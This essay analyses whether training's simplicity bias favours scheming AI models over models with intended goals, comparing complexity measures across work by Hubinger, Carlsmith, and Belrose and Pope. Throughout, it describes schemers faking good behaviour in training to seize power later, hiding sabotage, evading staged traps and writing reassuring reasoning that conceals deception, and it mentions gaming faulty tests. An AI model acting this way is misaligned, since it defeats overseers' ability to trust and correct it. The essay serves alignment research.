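# Which conclusions about learned goals hold on every plausible measure of complexity

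## What does it mean for one learned goal to be simpler than another?

A learned goal is whatever a modern AI system acts as though it is pursuing after training. Developers do not write this goal in by hand, and it may differ from the one they had in mind. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, want to predict which goal training will produce. One common argument is that training favours simple solutions, so if goal A is simpler than goal B, we should expect A. Some people conclude from this kind of argument that advanced systems will probably deceive their developers, while others conclude the reverse, partly because they measure complexity differently.

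### Training and inductive bias

A neural network uses a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn inputs into outputs. The parameters start at random values. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs on a batch of examples are from the correct ones. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch. This method is called gradient descent. For systems that act, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a reward for good behaviour takes the place of the loss. In both cases, developers specify what counts as a good score but not what goal the finished network should have.

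Many different functions can score well on the same training data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies a case small enough to count them. Its networks learned functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, and the networks trained on 64 of them. Each of the other 64 could have the answer 0 or 1, so 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked among these functions at random did no better than chance on the unseen inputs. An ordinary network did much better when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

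Inductive bias is whatever makes training pick one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Since all these solutions fit the data, the bias comes from the network's design, the spread of its starting weights and the training procedure. Mingard and colleagues changed the bias of one type of network by varying the spread of its starting weights. When they drew the weights from a narrow range, training usually found functions simpler than the target. A much wider range led to functions more complex than the target, although the networks still got every training example right.

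Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows the same thing with polynomials. When points lie on a straight line, a polynomial with many terms can pass through all of them in countless ways. If there is a penalty on the size of each coefficient, and the penalty is steeper for higher powers of x, the fitted polynomial is the straight line, because the higher terms increase the penalty without improving the fit. The penalty doesn't rule out any curve, and if the data bend, the fitted polynomial will bend too.

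*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes an inductive bias in Bayesian terms, as a choice of prior over functions. A prior is the probability of each possible function before the training data are taken into account.

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives the example of a picture classifier trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. A network that learned colour and a network that learned shape would perform identically in training, but if the colours were swapped, they would classify every picture differently. Hubinger says that gradient descent always finds the colour rule. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested three types of network with colour, shape, size and orientation all equally good guides to the label, and all three types relied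 mainly on colour. "Always" is still too strong, though. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter and colleagues, 2017) took a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and had it match new objects by either shape or colour. The network matched by shape in 68 per cent of cases on one set of pictures and 97 per cent on another.

Simplicity does not always get the last word, because fit counts as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model the trade-off as a total cost in bits:

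total cost = L + N × D

Here L is the length of a description of the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. A crude shortcut has a small L and a large D, so it beats a longer, more accurate model when data are scarce but loses to it once N is large enough. If two models predict the training data equally well, D is the same for both, so the second term cancels and the comparison depends only on L, however much data of the same kind is added.

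### Four goals with one training record

Learned goals can stand in this relation. In a common example, an agent playing a video game earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin, which sits at the end of the level throughout training. Four kinds of agent would do well at this game. They correspond roughly to the four classes of model in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a study of whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training.

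One agent has the intended goal, which is the goal the developers want it to have: getting the coin. A second agent is a reward-seeker, which wants reward in training for its own sake and collects the coin because coins bring reward.

A third pursues a misgeneralised proxy, something that coincided with the coin during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes one such agent, which learned to "go to the end of the level". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) stresses that developers can specify the reward correctly and still get a system that competently pursues the wrong goal once circumstances change.

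The fourth agent is a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of its own. That goal can be unrelated to the game, and the standard example is making as many paperclips as possible over the long run. The schemer collects the coin because it cares about something beyond the current round of training, understands that it is in training, and expects good performance now to give it, or other AI systems, more power afterwards.

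If the developers move the coin, the proxy agent runs past it and loses reward, and further training can correct the agent. The other three still go to the coin, because each has a reason to do whatever earns reward. Hubinger assumes training so varied that all the crude proxies have already failed, leaving a choice among models that behave identically for different reasons. These models can behave differently once training is over. The first agent keeps collecting coins, while the schemer may look for a chance to seize control. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on how to predict the motives of AI systems, makes the general point that near-identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

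The tie is an idealisation. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that when the reward is flawed, pursuing the intended goal does not earn the most reward. A coding agent graded by a faulty test will score higher by satisfying the test than by doing what was intended. Schemers can also score lower, for instance when they mistake a trap for a real opportunity. And a trained system may end up with a mix of motives that fits none of the four descriptions. Simplicity arguments matter most when scores are equal or nearly equal.

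### Five ways to measure complexity

A complexity measure assigns a function, program or trained network a number for how complex it is. Five families of measure come up in the debate over learned goals, and they do not all apply to the same kind of object.

| Measure | Object it measures | A solution counts as simple when |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | a program | a few bits are enough to write it down in a given language |
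| Parameter simplicity | a set of weights | the network uses few of its own parameters to encode the algorithm |
| Computation cost (speed) | a run | the model does little processing between input and output |
| Low-frequency bias | an input-output function | the output changes little when the input changes a little |
| Parameter norm or flatness | a set of weights | the weights are small (norm), or small changes to them barely raise the loss (flatness) |

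The best-known form of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen universal computer (one that can run any program). No general method can compute it, so researchers use substitutes such as the size of a compressed file. Scimeca and colleagues used a parameter count. They looked for the smallest network of a given type that could learn each rule, which had about 1,200 parameters for colour and about 17,600 for shape.

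Low-frequency bias is a preference for functions whose output fluctuates little, so the measure of complexity behind it is the amount of fluctuation. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, measure this by moving in a straight line from one training input to another and adding up the changes in output along the way. The preference appears during training, when deep networks learn the slowly varying part of a target function well before the rapidly varying part (*Spectral methods*, 2026).

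It matters which object a complexity measure is applied to, because a change to one object can leave another untouched. For example, a single unit of a network might multiply its input by 1, replace any negative result with zero, and multiply by 1 again. Changing the two weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves the output the same for every possible input, so any measure of the input-output function stays the same. But the sum of the squared weights, a standard form of the norm, rises from 2 to 100.01. Flatness has a similar weakness. Wilson notes that the usual way to calculate it gives different answers for the same network written in different parameters. Measures of a program and measures of its run can also disagree about which of two options is simpler. A short program can work out the millionth digit of pi slowly, while a stored table of a million digits gives the answer at once but takes far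 more space to write down.

Everyday talk of a "simple goal" ignores these differences. For example, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and because pursuing it takes no unnecessary instrumental reasoning (reasoning about means to some further end). The first reason most naturally concerns the description of the goal, while the second concerns the reasoning a model does during a run.

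Another difficulty is that none of the objects in the table is a goal. A goal is at most a part of a network, or a way to summarise what the network does. Hubinger avoids this problem with a simplified picture in which every candidate model consists of a world model, a planning procedure, and an objective. All the candidates need the same knowledge and planning ability, so any difference in complexity must lie in the objective. Carlsmith doubts that the parts separate cleanly, since a schemer also has to reason about when to play along and when to defect, which may take extra parameters. It is therefore safer to read "goal A is simpler than goal B" as a comparison of whole models, meaning that the simplest model that performs well because it has goal A is less complex than the simplest model that performs well because it has goal B.

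### From bits to odds

To get from a complexity score to a prediction, one needs a rule that connects complexity with probability. The standard rule is the simplicity prior:

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

P(f) is the prior probability of a solution f, K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra bit halves the prior probability. Suppose one solution takes 100 bits and another takes 110. Then

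P(first) / P(second) = 2^(−100) / 2^(−110) = 2^10 = 1,024

and the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. If both fit the training data perfectly, the data multiply both probabilities by the same factor and the odds stay at 1,024 to 1. A gap of 20 bits gives about a million to 1. Hubinger uses bits in this way to express how hard it would be to avoid a deceptive model. If the honest alternative is 10 bits behind, a modest change to training might make up the difference. If it is 10,000 bits behind, developers may have to rebuild the training process, and the odds against them are a number with more than 3,000 digits.

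These odds compare two individual solutions. A class of more complex solutions can be as probable as a single simpler one if the class has enough members. For example, 1,024 different goals, each ten bits longer than a rival goal, have the same total probability as the rival. This matters for schemers because a great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme.

The formula is informative about the world only if K is defined independently of prior probability. Carlsmith warns against what he calls trivial simplicity, where "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand" and the rule becomes true by definition. K must also be measured in bits. A count of processing steps or a sum of squared weights is not, so converting such a measure into odds requires an assumption about how strongly training penalises each unit of it. Whether real training follows the simplicity prior at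 all is a separate, empirical question.

Under this prior, changing the complexity measure can reverse a prediction. If one goal is ten bits simpler than another under K, it may be ten bits more complex under a different measure, suitably converted into bits. The odds would then change from 1,000 to 1 for that goal to 1,000 to 1 against it, even though the network, data and training procedure are the same. A conclusion is measure-robust if it is true on every complexity measure in a stated set of plausible ones. When someone argues that training will favour a schemer, or the intended goal, because it is simpler, we need to check whether the claim about which goal is simpler is measure-robust.

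## Which notion of complexity does each side of the scheming debate rely on?

People who argue that training favours schemers usually measure complexity by description length. Their critics look at how real neural networks compute, and ask whether networks learn scheming easily. Both sides could be right about their own measure, so the disagreement is partly about which measure describes what training favours.

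### Hubinger's argument from code length

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger's 2022 talk, makes the case for expecting schemers. It first distinguishes two pictures of training. In one, chance events early in a run determine what sort of model comes out, so predicting the result requires tracing the likely sequence of changes. In the other, every run ends at much the same solution, and general properties such as simplicity determine which one. The argument from complexity belongs to the second picture, which Hubinger thought slightly more likely.

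It adds up the costs of the three parts in Hubinger's simplified picture of a model:

C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimisation procedure) + C(goal)

Here C is the number of bits it takes to write a part down, and the optimisation procedure is whatever the model uses to plan. The first two terms are the same for every candidate, because Hubinger supposes that only models that plan well and understand the world, including what the developers want, succeed in training. Only the goal term can then differ, so Hubinger compares the simplest goal that each kind of model could have.

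A model with the intended goal built in has to carry a full description of that goal, which is long if the developers want something complicated. Hubinger also considers a model whose goal is to do whatever its developers want, which needs only an instruction for finding out what that is. This instruction is shorter, but it has to be right. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short rule for finding its mother, but the rule fails if it sees a human first. A schemer can have any goal that is long-term enough, such as making paperclips. Its goal doesn't have to describe what the developers want, because the schemer will work that out from its world model and do it for its own reasons.

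Let n be the number of bits in the intended goal and s the number in the simplest goal that leads to scheming. The schemer's goal is simpler by n − s bits. As developers ask for more complicated things, n grows and s stays the same. If s is 30, an intended goal of 40 bits leaves a gap of 10 bits, while one of 400 bits leaves a gap of 370. But an intended goal of 20 bits would be simpler than the schemer's on Hubinger's own measure. This can matter in practice, because Carlsmith notes that Hubinger elsewhere treats accurately predicting the next piece of text as a goal about as simple as the simplest long-term ones.

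This argument measures complexity by the description length of the algorithm that a model's weights implement. A listener objected that a schemer must be more complex because it needs a goal of its own plus a model of the training process. Hubinger replied that a schemer works out what to do for its developers in its activations, the temporary numbers a model computes for a particular input. Its weights, which stay fixed when it runs, therefore don't also need to store the answer as a goal. On this view, the extra work takes time but doesn't lengthen the algorithm's description.

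### The concession on speed

Hubinger accepts that a schemer needs more computation than a model with the intended goal, which acts on that goal directly. A schemer that wants paperclips, for example, has to work out that it should do what training rewards for now before it can start on the task. If training penalised computation heavily enough, it would favour the intended goal.

Hubinger doesn't expect this to help much, because of a phenomenon called double descent. As models trained on the same data get larger, their error on new examples can fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again. Hubinger showed such a curve for language models learning to translate, plotting error against the size of the model's internal representation. He assumed that a strong speed bias would select the smallest model that fits the training data almost perfectly. That model sits at the peak of the curve, so it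 does worse on new examples than a model of any other size.

Hubinger argues that real-world patterns tend to have short descriptions but may take a long time to compute. A larger model can do more computation, so it can use a shorter, slower algorithm, and such algorithms generalise better. Because developers want models that generalise, he expects them to move away from speed bias and towards the simplicity bias that favours schemers.

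This inference is weaker than it appears. A larger network of the same design has more parameters and also does more computation, so a graph of error against size can't show which of the two matters. If we measure the size of the smallest network that works by counting parameters, as Scimeca and colleagues did, the peak is evidence against choosing the model with the fewest parameters, and having few parameters is one kind of simplicity. Hubinger could answer that a large network may use few of its parameters, so the smallest network may not be the simplest, but in that case the curve doesn't directly measure either simplicity or speed.

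Carlsmith also reports an objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah that current models don't fit their training data perfectly, and so aren't in the situation the argument describes. The peak also concerns only the most extreme speed bias, in which only size matters once a model fits the data. Hubinger suggested a way to test his explanation. If double descent occurs because the smallest models aren't the simplest, the peak should disappear when researchers add candidate models in order of simplicity instead of size.

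### Carlsmith's kinds of simplicity

Hubinger's measure is an example of what Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity, which is measured by translating the algorithm inside a network into a programming language such as Python and taking the length of the program. The length depends on the language. Computer scientists often ignore this because an interpreter lets a program in one universal language run in another, so the lengths differ by at most a translation constant. Carlsmith is unsure whether one can ignore the constant when comparing goals. If it were several thousand bits, changing the language could erase or reverse a gap of 370 bits.

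Parameter simplicity avoids the translation because it counts the network's own parameters. Carlsmith suggests that training might use fewer parameters for a given job because the freed parameters can do other work that raises reward. He finds this the most convincing explanation of why simplicity would matter. However, Hubinger's argument doesn't automatically carry over to this measure, because the network may need parameters for the extra reasoning that scheming involves. Carlsmith says that Hubinger sometimes seems to switch between the two measures without distinguishing them.

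Carlsmith warns against trivial simplicity, in which "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because it is more probable. In this sense, calling schemers simple restates the claim that training is likely to produce them and gives no reason to believe it.

Some discussions assume that all serious measures of simplicity imperfectly track one objective quantity, which Carlsmith calls simplicity realism. He grants that different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume simplicity realism. If it is not assumed, evidence that training favours simplicity in one sense may not apply to another. Much of the evidence for simplicity bias concerns input-output functions whose outputs compress well. Hubinger's argument, however, requires a bias towards short algorithms among models whose outputs are identical throughout training.

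Carlsmith also doubts that the usual explanation of simplicity bias applies to goals. A learner that prefers simple patterns may predict well because the world contains many simple patterns. But there is no true goal in the world for a model's goal to match, so a preference for simple goals wouldn't improve its predictions in the same way. If training favours simple goals, it must do so for another reason, such as that they take fewer parameters to represent.

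### Charging for both length and time

Carlsmith thinks the extra computation that scheming requires probably counts against schemers more than their simpler goals count in their favor, though both effects may be too small to matter. A schemer has to decide to play along in training and check whether the time has come to defect. The checking could take a lot of computation if developers keep setting traps. Carlsmith compares it to planning a coup in a country where the police watch everyone and regularly stage fake opportunities. A schemer that sabotages its work before defecting also has to hide the sabotage.

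Some of this work could be stored. Instead of repeating the reasoning on every input, a schemer might keep the conclusion "do well in training" and look it up. But a stored conclusion takes up space in the weights, so the schemer saves time by accepting a longer description. To see what follows from this trade-off, suppose that training penalises both kinds of cost:

total cost = C + λ × T

C is the length of the model's program in bits, T is the number of steps it takes to run, and λ is the number of bits that training treats as equivalent to one step. The comparison is between three programs with the same world knowledge and planning procedure.

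| Program | What else it stores | What it does on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-goal model | the intended goal | plans for the intended goal |
| Schemer that works things out | a simple goal of its own | works out why to comply and what the developers want, then makes the same plan |
| Schemer that stores both goals | the intended goal, its own goal and a test for opportunities | runs the test, then makes the same plan |

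The schemer that stores both goals is longer and slower than the intended-goal model, so it ranks below it for every positive value of λ. This holds even when we count all the goals such a schemer might have. If every goal has a code, and no code is the beginning of another, then the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codes is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). All schemers of this kind together therefore have a smaller prior probability than the intended-goal model alone.

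The schemer that works things out has a better chance, since it saves the bits that the intended goal would have taken. The intended-goal model beats it if

λ × (extra steps the schemer takes) > (bits the schemer saves)

For example, if the schemer needs 150 fewer bits but takes 1,000 extra steps, a combined prior favours the intended-goal model whenever λ is above 0.15 bits per step. The prior therefore disfavours deception if storing a fact about what the developers want adds less to the combined complexity than working it out again on every run.

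That may well be true of facts that a model uses all the time. But a capable model might have to work out what people want just to do its tasks, and then the schemer would need few extra steps. The same possibility also helps a model that wants whatever its developers want. That model can also save bits by working out the details when it runs, and it doesn't need the additional reasoning about why to comply. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith gives a value for λ, so the formula shows only what the answer depends on.

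Very large values of λ favor lookup tables, which are often the fastest way to fit the training data but are useless for new inputs. Developers who want to use a speed penalty to select against schemers would need a λ high enough to penalize the extra reasoning that scheming requires but low enough to preserve useful reasoning.

### Belrose and Pope's case from real networks

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Most of their essay is about the argument that schemers are likely because there are many goals a schemer could have, but they also discuss simplicity. There they begin with the same ambiguity as Carlsmith. If likely hypotheses have short codes in the chosen language, "simple" only means "likely". The alternative is to look at the biases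 of real networks, which they think count against scheming.

They say modern deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower networks, adding up the results of short computations. Scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to fit into a shallow network. They also point to low-frequency bias, which seems to make a model less likely to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it is no longer being tested and that its scheming could succeed.

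Finally, Belrose and Pope object to Solomonoff induction, which they think inspired much of the literature on scheming. It is an idealised method of prediction that applies the simplicity prior to every possible program, however long the program takes to run. No real computer could carry it out, and Belrose and Pope say that neural networks look nothing like it. Carlsmith also gives little weight to arguments from Solomonoff induction. But the objection doesn't refute Hubinger, whose argument requires only a tendency towards short algorithms among those that a network can run. Running time is the more important difference between Solomonoff induction and neural networks. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant acknowledged assuming that deep networks behave more like a speed prior, which penalises programs that take longer to run, than like Solomonoff induction, and said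 that this should have been explicit.

Belrose and Pope also reject Hubinger's three-part picture of a model. They argue that a planner that can accept any goal has to keep information that is useful only for goals it doesn't have, and can't specialise in the one it has. They add that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. If they are right, a model's goal is spread through the network, and C(goal) isn't a separate term we can compare with everything else held equal. This would undermine the calculation for every kind of model, but it wouldn't show that the intended goal is simpler.

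Belrose and Pope challenge the simplicity argument by applying it to overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. An overfitting network can do something very simple outside the training set, such as giving the same answer every time, while a network that generalises has to behave in complicated ways on new inputs. Overfitting is therefore simpler, and the simplicity argument implies that training should tend to produce it. Since networks usually do generalise, they conclude that this form of argument is unsound.

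However, the parody omits that the overfitting network must also get the training examples right, which means storing the answers if it has no general rule. For the 64 training examples in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, a full list of answers takes about 64 bits, while a simple rule that produces them all can be much shorter. A schemer needs no such list, because it works out the right behaviour from the world model that Hubinger gives to every candidate. The parody therefore fails against an argument about the length of the whole program, but it works against anyone who calls a model simple after looking at only one part of it. Hubinger's comparison of goals avoids this mistake only if the models' other parts are equally complex.

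### Where low-frequency bias comes from

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether all networks prefer slowly varying functions. They took untrained networks with random weights and recorded their outputs over a grid of inputs. The result depended on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost every network produced a slowly varying function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With sine, Gaussian or tanh functions, greater depth and larger weights led to much more complex outputs.

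Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered the complexity, as did layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised it. The researchers also built a network with no bias towards low or high frequencies, although it was useless in practice. Their three measures of complexity, based on frequency, the order of polynomials and how well the outputs compress, agreed closely. This agreement gives some support to simplicity realism, but all three measures apply to input-output functions, and the comparison used functions of only two inputs. It doesn't show that a measure of programs or of computation would agree with them.

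In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues later changed the bias on purpose by learning a new activation function for each task. For image classification, the learned functions were close to the standard ones. For tabular data and for predicting numerical values, they made networks favour more complex solutions, and accuracy improved. On 16 tabular datasets, this closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees, which usually do better on such data.

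*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. New activation functions helped them learn four-digit addition two to three times faster. The gains were small on children's stories, Shakespeare and Wikipedia, which suggests that the standard transformer's bias already suits language. The models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and the effect of such changes may shrink with more data.

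Low-frequency bias comes from design choices and isn't a property of all networks. But current language models include several of the design choices that produce it, and random-weight transformers generate sequences of low complexity. Belrose and Pope's premise describes today's models reasonably well, though developers could weaken the bias by changing the design.

Whether a model's simplicity bias has increased can also depend on which measure of fluctuation one uses. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text. They gradually smoothed the activation functions of one model, which should strengthen its simplicity bias. The older measure, the summed change in output from *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. Their own measure, the model's sensitivity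 to coarse features divided by its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. In a larger model the trend was less regular.

Low-frequency bias does not by itself establish a bias against scheming. A small change is harder to define for text than for pictures. Adding "not" to an instruction is a small change by most measures, but a useful assistant must behave very differently in response. A language model must therefore learn some sharp changes in behaviour whatever its goal is. Also, not every schemer has to react to subtle cues. It could wait for an opportunity so obvious that its developers couldn't have staged it. Carlsmith points out that this schemer might wait too long and help its developers solve the problem of schemers in the meantime. That would make it less dangerous, but low-frequency bias does little to stop training from producing it, since its behaviour changes only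 on inputs very different from those in training.

### Depth and written-out reasoning

The idea that deep networks act like shallow ones goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). Residual connections let a signal skip any layer, so it can take many routes of different lengths from input to output. According to *On residual network depth* (2025), the short routes contribute most to the gradients that gradient descent uses to adjust the weights.

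*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found partial support for this in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 language models. The researchers skipped one layer at a time and found that skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the layers after it, and even less on the processing of later words. The layers in the second half mostly refined the model's prediction of the next word. The researchers also expected questions with several steps to use more layers than simple questions, because a later step needs the result of an earlier one, but they found no sign of this.

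Still, the first half of a large model contains dozens of layers, which appear to build on each other. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for the layer at which Qwen 2.5 models stop composing new features and start refining old ones. In a 64-layer version, one of their measures placed it between layers 42 and 46. A network that deep has enough layers for a few steps of if-then reasoning, although the evidence gives no reason to think it would use them this way.

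Written-out reasoning is a bigger difficulty for the argument from shallowness. Developers now train many models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Hu and colleagues compared such models with the ones they were trained from, found that the training hadn't increased the depth they used, and concluded that the improvement in reasoning comes from the longer text. Their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model on school mathematics, one measure gave an effective depth of 1 layer and another gave 23. But the general explanation is plausible, because a model takes in the text it has already written and so can use the result of one step as the input to the next. The number of layers limits how much it can do before it writes the next piece of text, but not how many steps it can take altogether.

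Shallowness is therefore an argument against silent scheming. A model could still work out a deceptive plan in writing, but its developers might read it. Hubinger warned that reading what a model writes is not guaranteed to reveal deception, because a deceptive model can write whatever will reassure its readers while the deception happens in the computation that produces the text. The less a model can do in that computation, the harder it would be to deceive them this way.

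Written reasoning also makes the amount of computation vary from one question to another. If training rewards short answers and short reasoning, a model uses less computation by being straightforward on easy questions. Hubinger thought this could help, but he expected some hard questions to need so much reasoning that scheming might be the easiest way to answer them. A model could then scheme on some inputs and not on others.

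### Schemer against intended goal, measure by measure

The answer to which is simpler, a schemer or a model with the intended goal, changes with the measure.

| Measure | Which is simpler? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, with the goal written out in full | the schemer | the intended goal must be complicated |
| Description length, given the concepts the model already has | probably the schemer, by a small margin | some concepts must have a lower pointer cost than others |
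| Parameter simplicity | unclear | whether the simpler goal saves more parameters than the extra reasoning takes |
| Computation cost | the intended goal | the schemer must do its extra reasoning when it runs |
| Low-frequency bias | the intended goal, for some schemers | the schemer must react to subtle cues |
| Parameter norm or flatness | unknown | neither side has worked this out |

The reversal between description length and amount of computation is the most secure, because Hubinger accepts both results. He and his critics can agree that a schemer has a shorter description but takes longer to run. They disagree about which difference matters more in training. The reversal under low-frequency bias is less certain, since it doesn't apply to a schemer that waits for an unmistakable opportunity.

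Therefore, neither the claim that a schemer is simpler than a model with the intended goal nor the opposite claim holds on every plausible measure of complexity. The double-descent argument was meant to show that description length is the measure that counts, but its evidence doesn't separate computation from the number of parameters. Belrose and Pope's evidence has the advantage of coming from real networks, but most of it concerns small functions or single steps of computation, and they have to extend it to the behaviour of a capable agent. Carlsmith's estimate that computation matters more depends on how many parameters the schemer's simpler goal would save, which may be very few if every candidate already has a concept of what its developers want.

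## How much of a large model does a goal take up?

Hubinger argues that a schemer's goal can be shorter than the intended one, but doesn't estimate how much shorter. Carlsmith looks for an estimate by asking how much of a large model's capacity a goal could use. He makes one estimate for storing a concept such as honesty, and another for pointing to a concept the model has already stored.

### The cost of storing a concept

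Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion parameters, which he takes to be roughly the size of GPT-4. Suppose that at most 1 per cent of its capacity goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. The average cost of a concept is then at most

10^12 × 0.01 / 10^4 = 10^6 parameters

If honesty took a million parameters to store as a goal and the simplest goal that leads to scheming took only one, a schemer would save 999,999 parameters, or a millionth of the model. Carlsmith thinks this estimate is conservative, since an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, each would take an average of 20,000 parameters.

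The conclusion doesn't depend much on the 1 per cent or the 10,000, neither of which was measured. Even if the model stored nothing but these 10,000 concepts, the average one would take up only a ten-thousandth of it.

The inference from the average concept to honesty is weaker. Carlsmith treats a million parameters as the most that honesty could need, but the calculation limits only the average, and some concepts may need far more parameters than others. The intended goal may also involve many concepts. If "act in accordance with human values" needs a hundred of them, at a million parameters each, they take up a ten-thousandth of the model.

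The calculation also assumes that each parameter serves only one concept. Networks can use the same parameters for many concepts, so honesty might involve far more than a million parameters. But a simpler goal saves only the parameters it frees for other uses, and it frees fewer when the network's concepts share more of them.

### The cost of pointing to it

In any case, a schemer wouldn't save those million parameters, because its world model has to include the concept of honesty too. Only the size of the pointer can differ, meaning the number of extra bits needed to make the concept the model's goal.

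Carlsmith pictures the model's concepts as entries in a numbered database. The intended goal might be entry 12,634 and reward entry 35,364, while some goal that leads to scheming is among the first 100. In binary, 12,634 has 14 digits and 100 has seven, so specifying the scheming goal would take about seven fewer bits than specifying the intended one.

To get an upper limit, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, that could become goals. A different string of 50 binary digits for each concept is enough to tell them all apart, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the pointer takes up

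50 / 10^12 = 1 / (2 × 10^10)

of the model, or one twenty-billionth. A schemer can't save more than the whole of the intended goal's pointer, so this is also the most it could gain. As a share of the model it is tiny, although under the simplicity prior 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10^15.

The number of concepts hardly matters here, because doubling it adds only one bit. The estimate also assumes that the model's code is reasonably efficient and that the intended goal has a pointer of about average length. A code that gives some concepts short pointers has to give others longer ones, so the intended goal's pointer could exceed 50 bits. It could also be shorter than average. Carlsmith notes that concepts that matter a lot during training may be easier to turn into goals, and the intended goal and reward are both such concepts.

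Carlsmith himself doubts that we should rely on the database picture. A network has no numbered entries and may store a concept as a pattern across thousands of units. Connecting a pattern across 10,000 units to the planning procedure might take 10,000 weights, which would still be only a hundred-millionth of the model. The number might also be the same for every concept, in which case the schemer would save no weights. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to understand, but it isn't clear why a model that understands both should need more parameters to pursue it.

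A complicated goal may not correspond to any single concept. Suppose describing what the developers want took a 10,000-word document, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 500,000. Each word would take about 19 bits to encode, and the whole document about 190,000. This is far more than 50 bits, but at one parameter per bit it is still only about a five-millionth of the model.

### Retraining a model with 13 numbers

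Carlsmith's figures are guesses. Researchers have since measured how small a change to a trained model can be and still make a large difference to what it does. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, left its weights fixed, and trained 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 76 to 91 per cent. With 120 new numbers it reached 95 per cent.

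Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another inside the network. For each matrix W, a standard calculation finds the directions in which W acts most strongly. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest and replaces W with

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two directions and come from W. Each P is a two-by-two table of random numbers that stays fixed during training. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Matrices in different parts of the network can share these numbers, so changing one number can adjust many matrices at once. When these numbers are all zero, the model is the same as before.

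Morris and colleagues trained the numbers by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem four times, and training made the more successful answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, did much less well, scoring 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The researchers think this is because the model has to absorb all the wording of a worked solution, including a lot that has nothing to do with getting the answer right. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but that information is about the task.

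Part of the jump from 76 to 91 per cent comes from a low starting score. In another comparison, Morris and colleagues used a starting score of 88.2 per cent from earlier work, and the model scored 91.8 per cent after training 13 numbers. Harder problems left more room for improvement. The average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well, perhaps because Qwen's earlier training had included similar problems.

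Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, applied TinyLoRA to ten models from four families. They used reinforcement learning and also a search that doesn't use gradients. The search sets the dials, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses the results so far to choose the next setting. With one to four dials, the search worked about as well as reinforcement learning, and better on some Qwen models. The effect of such small changes therefore doesn't depend on gradient descent.

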